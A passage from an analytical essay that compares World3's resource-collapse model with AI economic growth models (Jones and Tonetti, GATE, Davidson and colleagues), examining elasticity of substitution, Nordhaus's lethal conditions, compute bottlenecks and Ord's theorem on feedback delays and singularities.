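In the slower calibration, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. The three futures look the same for about 75 years, so data from the next few decades could not distinguish them. The faster calibration starts in 2020 with growth at about double its actual rate, so it is an extreme case, and Jones and Tonetti present it as one. They expect the real economy to fall between the two.

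The model's condition for an explosion resembles that of Davidson and colleagues. In the intermediate future, a 1% rise in output eventually raises the stock of ideas by 1/3%, because β is 3. In the slower calibration, a 1% rise in ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better. After weighting by what people and machines earn, and allowing for the extra capital, this raises income per person by about 2.8%. A 1% rise in output therefore leads to a further rise of roughly 0.95%, just under the 1% needed for an explosion. If the population grew by 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but so slowly that the change would hardly show this century. In the faster calibration, machines improve by 9.96% instead of 4.13%, and a 1% rise in output leads to a further rise of about 2.06%, enough for an explosion.

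A simple calculation, which neither paper makes, helps compare their numbers. If a 1% rise in ideas makes machines 9.96% better, then the diminishing returns to improving machines are 3 ÷ 9.96, or about 0.3. That is close to the 0.2 that Davidson and colleagues use for hardware. In the slower calibration the figure is about 0.7. A σ of 0.3 and the speed at which machines take over the remaining tasks therefore explain more of the disagreement over timing than the rate of hardware improvement does. Jones and Tonetti calculate that a simple version of the fast case, without the gradual removal of weak links, would reach infinity in 23 years, while their full simulation takes about 40.

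The exact figures are still changing. Income in 2060 was 19% above the old trend in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft and 13% above it in the March draft. Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show slightly faster growth in both calibrations, with the highest growth rate marked for the fast case at 13%, up from 9.6% in March.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor dates that 13% to 2040 and predicts at least 30% by then instead. Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects faster automation, with robots matching a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade. Human work would then no longer be the weak link, and a low σ between tasks would stop mattering. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's equations once machines do every task, so the dispute is about when that happens.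 Bayesian Investor's evidence is mostly the rapid rise in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and extending this trend to nursing or rewiring a house is a further assumption. Jones and Tonetti rely on a century of past automation, including tractors and spreadsheets, which may be a poor guide to machines that can learn new tasks in general.

### How the structures compare with World3

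Judging from their descriptions, the economic models are smaller than World3, which has about 150 equations and more than 400 numbers. GATE has over forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, and needs a numerical search to find the planner's best choices. Jones and Tonetti's model of the future fits into about ten equations. The explosion condition needs only eight numbers, so anyone can check the 13% threshold by hand. World3's collapse is much harder to trace, because depletion, food, pollution and population all act on one another. But a small model can be wrong because it leaves out something that would have changed the answer.

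| | World3 | GATE | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | People and firms follow fixed rules | A planner chooses the best path | Firms choose the cheaper of machine and worker |
| How investment is set | Whatever output remains after other uses | The planner's choice | 20% of output |
| Technology | Changed by the modellers in a chosen year | Grows with AI research | Grows with research |
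| Population | Depends on food, income, health care and pollution | Does not respond to growth | Grows by 1% a year |
| Nonrenewable resources | A stock that runs down | An optional input in fixed supply | None |

The models' decision rules push their results in opposite directions. People in World3 respond to scarcity according to fixed tables, and often late, while the planner in GATE's basic version foresees everything and never invests too late by mistake. Real investors are somewhere in between. Perfect foresight would make collapse easier to avoid in World3, and World3's decision rules would probably delay GATE's growth rates or prevent them. Although firms in Jones and Tonetti's model compare costs, the model resembles World3 in that the shares of output going to investment and research stay fixed even when their returns rise sharply.

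The models also differ in which variables respond to growth. In World3, population, food, pollution and resources do, but technology does not. In the AI growth models, technology responds to growth, while population and resources mostly stay outside the feedback loops. World3's stock of resources can only fall, whereas the stock of ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model can only grow, and tasks that machines have taken over never return to people. Investment that raises output in World3 also uses up what later output needs, while investment in the AI models adds to it.

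## Whether scarce inputs can be replaced

The effect of a shrinking stock of resources or a growing stock of machines on output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. Long-run growth follows the slowest-growing input when σ is below 1 and the fastest-growing input when σ is above 1. An economist can therefore get decline or acceleration from nearly the same equation by changing σ. Output also depends on technology, which can make a scarce input go further.

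### Four conditions that end growth

In 1992, Nordhaus examined World3 and its revised version. He first reproduced their pessimistic results in an ordinary growth model, where output depends on labour, capital, land, natural resources and technology. He then described four "lethal conditions", all present in World3, any one of which leads to stagnation, decline or collapse.

1. Natural resources are essential, with σ below 1. As they run down, their share of income rises towards 100%, and in the end output shrinks as fast as resource use does.
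2. Land is essential for growing food. Output stops growing, and output per person falls as fast as the population rises.
3. Population rises with income. Every gain in living standards brings more people, until wages are back at subsistence. If resources are essential too, the number of people the economy can support dwindles towards extinction.
4. Pollution rises in fixed proportion to output, accumulates, and becomes catastrophic above some level. Output then has a ceiling.

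Nordhaus used carbon dioxide as his example of the pollution ceiling. He supposed that doubling its concentration in the air would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could ever cut emissions per unit of output. Doubling the concentration would take about 600 billion tons of carbon. Natural processes would remove roughly a 120th of that each year, or 5 billion tons, and only two thirds of new emissions stay in the air, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year indefinitely. It was already emitting 6 billion, so output could grow by another quarter. Nordhaus added that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

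Economists usually reply to World3 that buyers switch to something else when a scarce material becomes expensive. Nordhaus accepted that this reply fails under the lethal conditions. A high price signals scarcity, but even a perfect market cannot prevent the decline if nothing can replace the resource. Doubling the resource stock, as Meadows and colleagues did in one of their runs, only delays the decline. Continuing technical progress would help, but World3 does not include it.

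He went a little far in writing that World3 allows no substitution between abundant inputs and scarce ones such as land, because its farmers can raise yields with fertiliser and machinery. The criticism fits minerals better. Extra capital can be used to mine poorer ores in World3, but factories never use less of a mineral when it becomes scarce.

### The 0.25% threshold

To reverse the result, Nordhaus changed two assumptions. He set σ to 1 for all inputs, which gives the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard form in which every input keeps the same share of income however scarce it becomes. He also let technology improve by a constant percentage, h, every year. In his example labour receives 60% of income, capital 20%, and land and resources 10% each. Population grows by 1% a year. The economy uses up 0.5% of the remaining resources each year, so the amount it uses also falls by 0.5%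 a year. Output per person then grows at this rate:

growth = (h − 0.2 × 1% − 0.1 × 0.5%) ÷ 0.8 = (h − 0.25%) ÷ 0.8

The first subtraction is the growth lost as land and resources are divided among more people, and 0.2 is the combined share of income that goes to land and resources. The second is the growth lost by using fewer resources each year. Dividing by 0.8 accounts for the extra capital that higher output pays for. Living standards rise if h is above 0.25% a year and fall if it is below.

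| Technical progress per year (h) | Growth of output per person | Output per person after a century (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.31% | 0.73 |
| 0.2% | −0.06% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.94% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 2.19% | 8.7 |

Nordhaus estimated historical progress in developed countries at 1% to 2% a year, well above the threshold. Even with faster depletion, in which resource use fell by 5% a year instead of 0.5%, the threshold would rise only to 0.7%, still below that range.

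Nordhaus introduced easy substitution and technological progress together. The first row shows that easy substitution without progress is not enough. Progress without easy substitution may be enough, depending on its rate, h. If resources are essential, long-run output grows at h − 0.5% a year, so with population growing by 1% a year, living standards rise only if h is above 1.5%. Nordhaus did not work out this case, but it follows from his other assumptions. Lowering σ until resources are essential therefore raises the threshold for h from far below the historical range to the middle of it.

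Cobb-Douglas also implies much smaller losses from very large resource cuts than a lower σ does. If an economy that spends 10% of its income on resources cuts its resource use by 99%, with everything else unchanged, output falls by 37% under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) and by 91% with σ = 0.5. Nordhaus did not claim to know which value is right. He thought critics of World3 would have gone too far if they had said its pessimistic scenario could not happen, and he called the dispute an empirical one.

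### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti ask the opposite question. What happens to output when one input becomes unlimited instead of scarce? Suppose machines could do some set of tasks, such as all of today's software work, in infinite quantity, and nothing else changed. Call the share of income that those tasks earn today s. The production function adds up one term for these tasks and one for all the others, each raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. If σ is below 1 that power is negative, so the term for the unlimited tasks shrinks to zero. The other term made up 1−s of the original sum, and it is all that remains. Undoing the power gives the change in output:

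new output ÷ old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

| σ between tasks | Output multiplied by, if s = 2% (software) | Output multiplied by, if s = 1/3 (all cognitive work) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Software earns about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti use half of labour's earnings, or a third of GDP, as a stand-in for all work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Jones told a Stanford audience that infinite software would make the country "just 2% richer". That is right if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, when the arithmetic is the same as for a person who spends 2% of the working day on a task and gets about 2% more done once it takes no time. At 0.3, the value he and Tonetti prefer, the gain is below 1%.

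The formula assumes that the labor and equipment used for the remaining tasks stay fixed. If the people and equipment freed by automation moved to those tasks and were just as useful there, the exponent would become 1/(σ−1). Calculated from the same production function, automating all cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would then raise output by 78% instead of 19%. Not all programmers would make good electricians, so the real gain from full cognitive automation would lie between these figures, and 19% is too low an estimate. Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let workers move between tasks.

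### Have economists changed sides?

In 1992 an economist answered a forecast of collapse by modelling inputs as easy to replace, whereas many economists now doubt forecasts of explosive growth on the grounds that inputs are hard to replace. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes this case with Jones's weak-link argument. The mathematics is that of the first lethal condition, with human work in place of minerals. If some tasks always need people, the economy in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually grows at 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

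Different values of σ do not by themselves make the two positions contradictory, because an elasticity applies to a particular set of inputs. For example, telephone companies replaced copper wire with glass fibre, but we can't infer from that whether a machine can calm a frightened patient.

Automating a task also differs from substituting one task for another. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, as a combine harvester replaces people threshing by hand, but more threshing can't make up for a field that nobody planted. So σ can be low between tasks even as machines take over one task after another. Replacing copper cable with glass fiber is also a switch within a task, in this case carrying calls. Jones and Tonetti's model includes such switches, which World3 leaves out.

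There is a real tension, though, over what scarcity does to invention. Economists told the Club of Rome that a high price for copper would set people looking for alternatives. By the same reasoning, high wages for the tasks that machines cannot do should set people looking for machines that can. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes this point against Jones and Tonetti. In their equations all research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task by a fixed rule, and nobody can aim research at a bottleneck. World3 lacks the same mechanism, for minerals. (Coey does not mention World3, and the parallel is an inference.)

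The best defence of the sceptical economists is that keeping ahead of depletion requires much less progress than sustaining explosive growth. Keeping ahead of depletion required progress of 0.25% a year under Nordhaus's assumptions, or 1.5% under harsher ones, and past progress had been about that fast. For the economy to grow 30% a year, scarcity would have to spur the development of replacements far faster than it ever has.

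### Estimates of σ

Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 from research on capital and labour, since nobody can measure σ between tasks directly. They cite an analysis by Gechert and colleagues that pools many studies and finds an average of 0.3, along with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young (2025). Firms can replace labour with capital partly by automating more tasks, so these figures should be upper limits for σ between tasks. The predicted gain still differs widely for values up to 0.7. In the formula above, unlimited cognitive work multiplies output by 1.19 at σ = 0.3 and by 2.6 at σ = 0.7. Epoch AI's GATE model uses 0.61.

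They also look at what the economy pays for computers. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes very abundant should earn a smaller share of income, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. Information technology's share of American private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since dropped to about 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. The drop is consistent with a σ below 1 but doesn't measure it. Each newly automated task raises the share, and cheaper computing on tasks already automated lowers it, so the drop shows only that the second effect has been larger.

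Nordhaus himself applied this kind of reasoning to AI, in work circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), his model of an approaching singularity needs σ between capital and labour to be above 1, and it assumes that capital's productivity grows exponentially for reasons outside the model. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100%, and growth keeps speeding up. He also devised tests for signs of this in the data. According to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), the results suggested that the singularity was not near. Those tests predate ChatGPT, but the falling income share of computers also suggests that it is not near.

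Explosive growth may not require Nordhaus's condition that σ exceed 1, though. *Data-Driven Automation* models an economy in which firms collect data that let machines take over more tasks, while extra capital makes the machines plentiful. Either process alone gives finite growth, but together they send output to infinity at a finite date, without the assumption that capital and labour are easy substitutes.

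For AI research, the scarce input may be something other than people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the only direct estimate of σ for any of these in the AI industry. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, and found that computing power per employee rose a great deal as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated σ between research compute and research labour at 2.58, which means that adding many AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed supply of chips.

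They then changed one assumption and supposed that researchers need a number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than raw computing power. As the models grew, the cost of those experiments rose faster than wages. On this basis the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, no number of researchers can make up for a lack of experiments.

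Whether AI software can improve explosively with a fixed supply of chips depends mostly on which estimate of σ is right. With σ above 1, an explosion happens if β, the strength of diminishing returns to research, is below 1, or below a somewhat lower threshold if researchers duplicate one another's work. With σ below 1, it happens only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier as knowledge grows. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

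Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both rest on 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption nearly fixes the number of large experiments, which undermines the second estimate in particular. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking can replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests, among other possibilities, that researchers might extrapolate better from small experiments or turn to methods that need less computing. These are reasons to doubt a σ near zero, but nobody has measured how much computing power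 such methods could replace.

### Can automation outrun the weak links?

Davidson and colleagues find that automation can overcome bottlenecks if it is fast enough, and we can estimate roughly how fast that is. Suppose machines do a fraction f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and people, who are equally good at every task, concentrate on the rest. Output can then reach at most (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could produce by themselves. The table gives this ceiling for the extreme case of σ = 0, for Jones and Tonetti's value and for GATE's.

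| Share of tasks automated (f) | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.3 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

The tasks that people still do limit output at every stage of automation, but the limit rises each time machines take over another task and people concentrate on the rest. Once machines can do every task, this limit disappears because they can reproduce themselves without people, as Trammell and Korinek point out.

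Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks left to people in American private business has shrunk by about 1.7% a year since 1950. At σ = 0.3 this raises the ceiling by about 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% annual growth they measure in labour-augmenting productivity, so the formula describes the past well. For the ceiling to rise by 30% a year, the share left to people would have to shrink by about 17% a year at σ = 0.3, 10% at σ = 0.6 and 23% at σ = 0. The necessary pace therefore varies by a factor of about two across the range of plausible estimates of σ, but even the slowest is about six times the historical pace.

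In a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to a low σ, which the post gives as 0.2, slightly lower than the 0.3 in the March draft. But by the figures above, the pace of automation matters more, and the post's own forecast also depends on it. Bayesian Investor expects energy supply and other physical limits to remain weak links after 2030.

Whether machines are taking over tasks at anything like 17% a year is easier to study in AI research than in the economy as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) applies the same ceiling to AI research, holding the number of chips and human researchers constant. In its model, AI progress explodes only if AI systems take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough to keep raising the ceiling, and also become efficient enough, in work done per chip, for research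 output to reach it. Neither can make up for the other. If AI systems automate more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are only spread more thinly.

For the first requirement, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The length of software and research tasks that the best systems complete in half of attempts has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this trend and the spread of task lengths, he concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. He attributes just under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power. The software part alone would shrink the share left to people by more than two thirds a year, far faster than any rate Jones and Tonetti find in the wider economy.

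Tadepalli then drew random values for his six inputs 200,000 times, from ranges that reflect the published evidence. An explosion followed in 49% of the draws. Uncertainty about σ accounted for only 2% of the variation in whether an explosion happened, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency improvement. At his central values, automation exceeds its requirement by so much that it would still do so if σ were zero.

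That result is striking but narrower than it seems. He drew σ only from values between 0 and 0.83, which excludes values above 1, where bottlenecks vanish. His model also omits the computing power needed for experiments and training, which is the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear endpoint, which AI systems may master sooner than the vaguer parts of research, such as deciding what to work on. Jones makes a similar point about computers, which invert matrices quickly, though people still choose which ones to invert.

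Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes another limit that would remain after machines had taken over all research. Adding researchers helps only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. In standard models, every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. According to the essay, this is implausible, though automated research should still produce an explosion eventually.

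Coey makes further objections to Jones and Tonetti, prompted by the gap between what AI companies expect and the 4% gain in output by 2040 in the Jones and Tonetti draft of February 2026. One is that their model contains nothing specific to AI, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI research in particular. Another is that AI may change the numbers they treat as constants, such as how hard new ideas are to find. A third is that the model should include "digital workers" as a separate input that grows with investment. This change would matter only if digital workers could do tasks that other machines could not, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. Whether they could is again a question about the pace of automation.

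Coey's most interesting suggestion is that people and machines often do a task together. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician more productive without replacing them, the weak links get stronger. Jones and Tonetti chose their figure of 0.5% a year for human improvement by introspection. Coey concedes that extensions are much easier to propose than to build, and nobody has yet put these into a calibrated model.

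Bayesian Investor also questions whether the tasks that resist automation are essential. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor accepts that dementia care or sport may resist automation, but argues that industry could expand without them. Robot factories could multiply without kindergartens, but GDP includes kindergartens at the price people pay for them. If σ is below 1, that price would rise until such services took up most of people's spending. Growth in world output, the usual measure of an explosion, would then slow even as the factories kept multiplying.

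## Which feedback loops are included, and how long they take

As soon as *The Limits to Growth* came out, economists told the Club of Rome that expensive copper would send people looking for alternatives (Jacobs and Likaj 2022). This is a balancing loop, in which scarcity raises the price, a higher price leads people to use less, search for more and invent substitutes, and the scarcity eases. In system dynamics terms, the economists were arguing that World3 had the loop that drives growth but lacked the one that would slow resource use in time.

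The MIT economist Robert Solow thought this omission determined the result in advance. In a 1973 essay, quoted at length in Spodek's *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth*, he listed the assumptions: stocks are finite, the economy uses them ever faster, and nothing makes consumption taper off as they run out. He wrote that such a system has to collapse and that "you hardly need a giant computer" to find that out.

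*On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974) contains interviews with critics and defenders of the models. Nordhaus, speaking mainly about World2, complained that when resources run out in the model, prices do not change and firms neither economise nor recycle. The model also had no political system. He thought rising prices would signal shortages of things that someone can own, such as coal or oil, but not of clean air and water, for which he looked to politics.

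### How Forrester replied

Forrester, Low and Mass published their reply to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). According to Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), an important part of the dispute was about births. Nordhaus had taken one equation, which links births to living standards, held everything else constant and found that the curve did not match national data. Forrester and his co-authors answered that other influences on births also vary in the real data, and that the complete model gives birth rates roughly like the observed ones.

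This is a good point about method, since plotting one link of a loop doesn't show how the loop behaves. But running the whole model doesn't show the effect of prices, because the model doesn't include them.

Forrester argued in his own interview with Oltmans that prices determine who gets the remaining supplies but cannot add anything to the earth's crust. Both models already included the extra effort needed to work poorer deposits, which is the real cause of the rising price. He also expected that adding money and prices would make the models less stable. The 1972 book treats prices similarly. It mentions rising resource prices in its account of the standard run, and World3 represents them by the growing share of capital used for mining and drilling.

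Forrester was right about some of the things that a higher price does, and the others are the ones the economists cared about.

| Effect of a higher price | Is it in World3? |
|---|---|
| Firms work poorer deposits at greater cost | Yes |
| More of the economy's output goes to what is scarce | Yes, for food and services |
| People and firms use less of the material for the same output | No, use per person depends only on income |
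| Firms look for new deposits | No, the modellers fix the total at the start |
| Inventors develop substitutes | No, except where the modellers change a number by hand |

In World3, scarcity reduces resource use only by making people poorer. Forrester did say that World2's stock of capital included scientific knowledge, because knowledge, like capital, builds on itself and decays. But he listed its uses as higher living standards, faster accumulation of capital and better farm yields, and did not include making the same goods from less ore.

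A calculation that neither side made gives an idea of how strong the missing loop would have to be. Suppose that use of a resource would grow by 4% a year at a constant price, that supplies would last 250 years at today's rate of use, and that each 1% rise in price cuts use by 0.5%. (The last number is invented.)

| Yearly rise in price | Growth in use | Years until supplies run out |
|---|---|---|
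| None | 4% | 60 |
| 4% | 2% | 90 |
| 8% | None | 250 |

One doubling of the price would add only about eight years. The price has to keep rising, and at 8% a year it would be about 2,200 times higher after a century. Long before then, buyers would have switched to something else or gone without. Saving provides more time, and the outcome depends on whether substitutes arrive in that time.

Neither side denied that the price loop exists, and much of the disagreement was about its speed. Solow granted that private markets might respond too slowly and on faulty information. Forrester quoted the Yale economist Henry Wallich, who doubted that resource prices reflected future shortages and observed that people move away from crowded, expensive regions only after long delays. In a later essay on intervening in systems, Donella Meadows described prices as a useful balancing loop that governments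 and companies keep distorting, for instance with subsidies.

Pollution is a harder case for the critics because it ends growth in several of World3's runs and polluters usually pay nothing for it. Solow proposed charging them, and cited an estimate that cleaning up would cost about 2% of American national income by 2000, up from 1% in 1970. Such charges are another balancing loop, but they depend on legislatures, which World3 leaves out. Its runs show what could happen if nobody responds, and the economists agreed that pollution required a response.

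### Which loops the AI growth models omit

GATE comes from economics, but like World3 it has no prices, and it also lacks wages and interest rates. Its planner makes up for much of this by economising on scarce inputs roughly as a perfect market would, whereas World3 has no planner. But using a planner also leaves out the ways in which real markets respond slowly or badly.

*GATE* lists many of its own omissions. Its AI companies do not compete, so none rushes ahead of a rival or holds back a product to protect its profits. The model has no rule reserving work for human judges or lawyers, and displaced workers spend no time retraining or looking for jobs. Economic conditions can change when a task is automated, but not the order in which tasks are automated. The model also has no prices, wages or interest rates, which leaves fewer results to check against data.

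Some of the loops that Epoch AI left out of GATE would speed growth up. One is the effect of AI on research outside AI, which Davidson and colleagues include. GATE excludes it partly because it would often make growth hyperbolic, and a planner cannot sensibly maximise consumption that goes to infinity.

Models often assume the pace of automation rather than calculate it. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, built a model to compare ways of taxing AI. Wossnig calls the pace of automation, the largest real-world uncertainty, "an input, not a result". In the model's basic version, the share of tasks that machines do rises along an S-shaped curve from half to about 95%, whatever happens to wages, profits or politics.

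Wossnig's model also rules out a recession caused by weak demand, in which machines replace workers, workers spend less, firms sell less, and firms then buy fewer machines. This feedback loop can't start because output in the model always equals what the economy is able to produce. Wossnig assumes that people spend 85% of their income from work and 35% of their income from capital. In his simulations, labour keeps about 60% of income if AI creates many new tasks for people and about 40% if it creates few. Ignoring taxes, foreign owners and spending out of wealth, consumption would be 65% of output in the first case and 55% in the second. Investment automatically makes up the difference in the model. In a real economy, firms would have to choose to invest another 10% of output while their customers were spending a smaller share of it. They might do so during a rush to build data centres, but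 they might not.

Whether these omissions matter as much as the missing prices in World3 depends on whether the omitted force grows with automation. A licensing rule that kept machines out of medicine for ten years would postpone an explosion. A government that restricted automation more tightly whenever unemployment rose could permanently hold the automated share below the explosion threshold. The models described so far can represent an obstacle like the licensing rule with a later date or a lower automated share, but none includes a restriction that tightens as unemployment rises.

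The reinforcing loops are uncertain too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that better AI may not improve the activities that hold research back, and that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes, better chips have long powered the tools that design chips, yet chip research still needed ever more people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a loop that studies of a single company would miss. If AI developers benefit from one another's improvements, progress across the industry can feed on itself even when no one company's progress does. The strength of these loops in practice is largely unmeasured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves to future work the task of estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included.

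### Borrowed money in the loop

In the model by Davidson and colleagues, higher output pays for more research. At present, lenders supply a good deal of the money before the output exists. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread. AI investment may also be raising real interest rates around the world.

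Higher interest rates would be a balancing loop, but perhaps a weak one for equipment that loses value quickly. Wossnig assumes that AI equipment loses 18% of its value each year. If interest rates rose from 5% to 8%, owning $100 of it would cost $26 a year instead of $23, an increase of 13%. For a building that loses 4% a year, the cost would rise from $9 to $12, or by a third.

A change of mood among lenders could have a much larger effect. Optimism brings in money to buy chips, and the better AI systems that result justify the optimism. The loop can run in reverse if earnings disappoint. Forrester expected that adding finance to World2 would make it less stable. Whether or not he was right about copper, the Bank's warning suggests that his point applies to AI.

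### Twenty years in World3

The 1974 technical volume sets many of World3's delays at 20 years.

| What takes time | Years |
|---|---|
| Pollution becomes harmful after its release | 20 |
| Family customs adjust to a change in income | 20 |
| Parents notice that people are living longer | 20 |
| Spending on health services lengthens lives | 20 |
| Children grow old enough to become parents | 15 |
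| Factories and machines wear out | 14 |

With a 20-year delay, some pollution becomes harmful well before 20 years have passed. The program passes pollution through three stages in a row, so about a fifth of a sudden release has become harmful after 10 years, nearly three fifths after 20 and 94% after 40. If releases grow by 4% a year, the pollution becoming harmful at any moment is only about half of what factories and farms are releasing. If releases then stopped growing, the amount becoming harmful each year would still roughly double, before counting any build-up in the environment.

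These delays explain the pollution crises better than the standard run. The cost of obtaining resources in World3 stays flat until about 40% of the original stock is gone, then rises with depletion, with no lag. Industry would therefore peak and decline even if people and the environment responded to everything immediately. Delay mostly affects the population, which keeps growing for about 15 years after food per person peaks and so has further to fall.

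### Ord's theorem

The delays in World3 postpone the response to a problem, but a delay can also slow growth itself by making each pass around the reinforcing loop take longer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks whether a loop that takes time can reach a singularity. In the usual equations, each tiny improvement immediately starts producing further improvements, whereas developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build the next one.

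Suppose AI capability starts at 1, and its yearly gain is the square of its current level. If the gain feeds back continuously, the equation gives infinite capability after exactly one year. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year, capability is 2 after one year, then 6, then 42, then 1,806, and about 3.3 million after five. Capability in the second case grows much faster than exponentially, but it never reaches infinity.

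If each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total added in that period is also finite.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also proves exactly when a singularity occurs. Each trip around the loop must get shorter fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time, and the gains must also add up without limit. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, there is no singularity however much each trip adds, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many trips fit into about a century, and there is a singularity even if the nth trip adds only 1/n.

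Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs doing the research to build faster computers. Each doubling of computer speed makes the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take 1 year, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the whole infinite series takes four years. The right-hand column below shows what happens if no doubling can take less than 0.25 years.

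| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a minimum of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum, there are four doublings a year, so speed rises sixteenfold every year, and there is no singularity. The two columns agree until shortly before the singularity. (In this example the gain per trip is fixed at a doubling. If it grew from one trip to the next, growth would keep accelerating even with the minimum in place.)

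It is hard to deny that any physical feedback loop takes some minimum time. Ord mentions loops that take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months, such as improving how developers train a model, and seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software around itself. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon because they change only a small part of what makes AI research productive. He thinks growth could plausibly start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

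However, Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to reach infinity in reality. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches a singularity within six years, but his result implies that its equations stop being a good description before then, and earlier still if the loops are slow. His result also makes accelerating growth weaker evidence of a coming singularity. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many readers would think a singularity had begun, but a growth rate that rises by the same amount each month never produces one.

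The theorem does not rule out explosive growth, because growth of 30% a year requires no singularity. It requires a large enough gain on each trip around the feedback loop, and how large depends heavily on how long each trip takes.

| Time to go around the loop | Gain per trip needed for 30% a year |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 7% |
| 1 year | 30% |
| 5 years | 3.7-fold |
| 20 years | 190-fold |

A loop that passes through human births takes about 25 years a generation, so it would need to multiply output about 700-fold each time to produce explosive growth. The old loop from output to people to ideas could therefore never have done so. Software research is the fastest loop in the table, and hardware is in between. Hardware matters more because it supplies most of the feedback in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition. That condition leaves out how long each loop takes, and chip factories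 and power stations take years to build. The loop that does most to make growth explosive in the equations is thus also one of the slowest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that once AI research is moving quickly, the length of the development cycle limits how fast progress can feed on itself.

### When the response comes late

Delays have opposite effects in the two debates because they affect different feedback loops. Long generation times slow an AI explosion, while long delays in World3 make the damage worse by holding up the responses that would have limited it. Most AI growth models leave out this second kind of delay, though they could include it.

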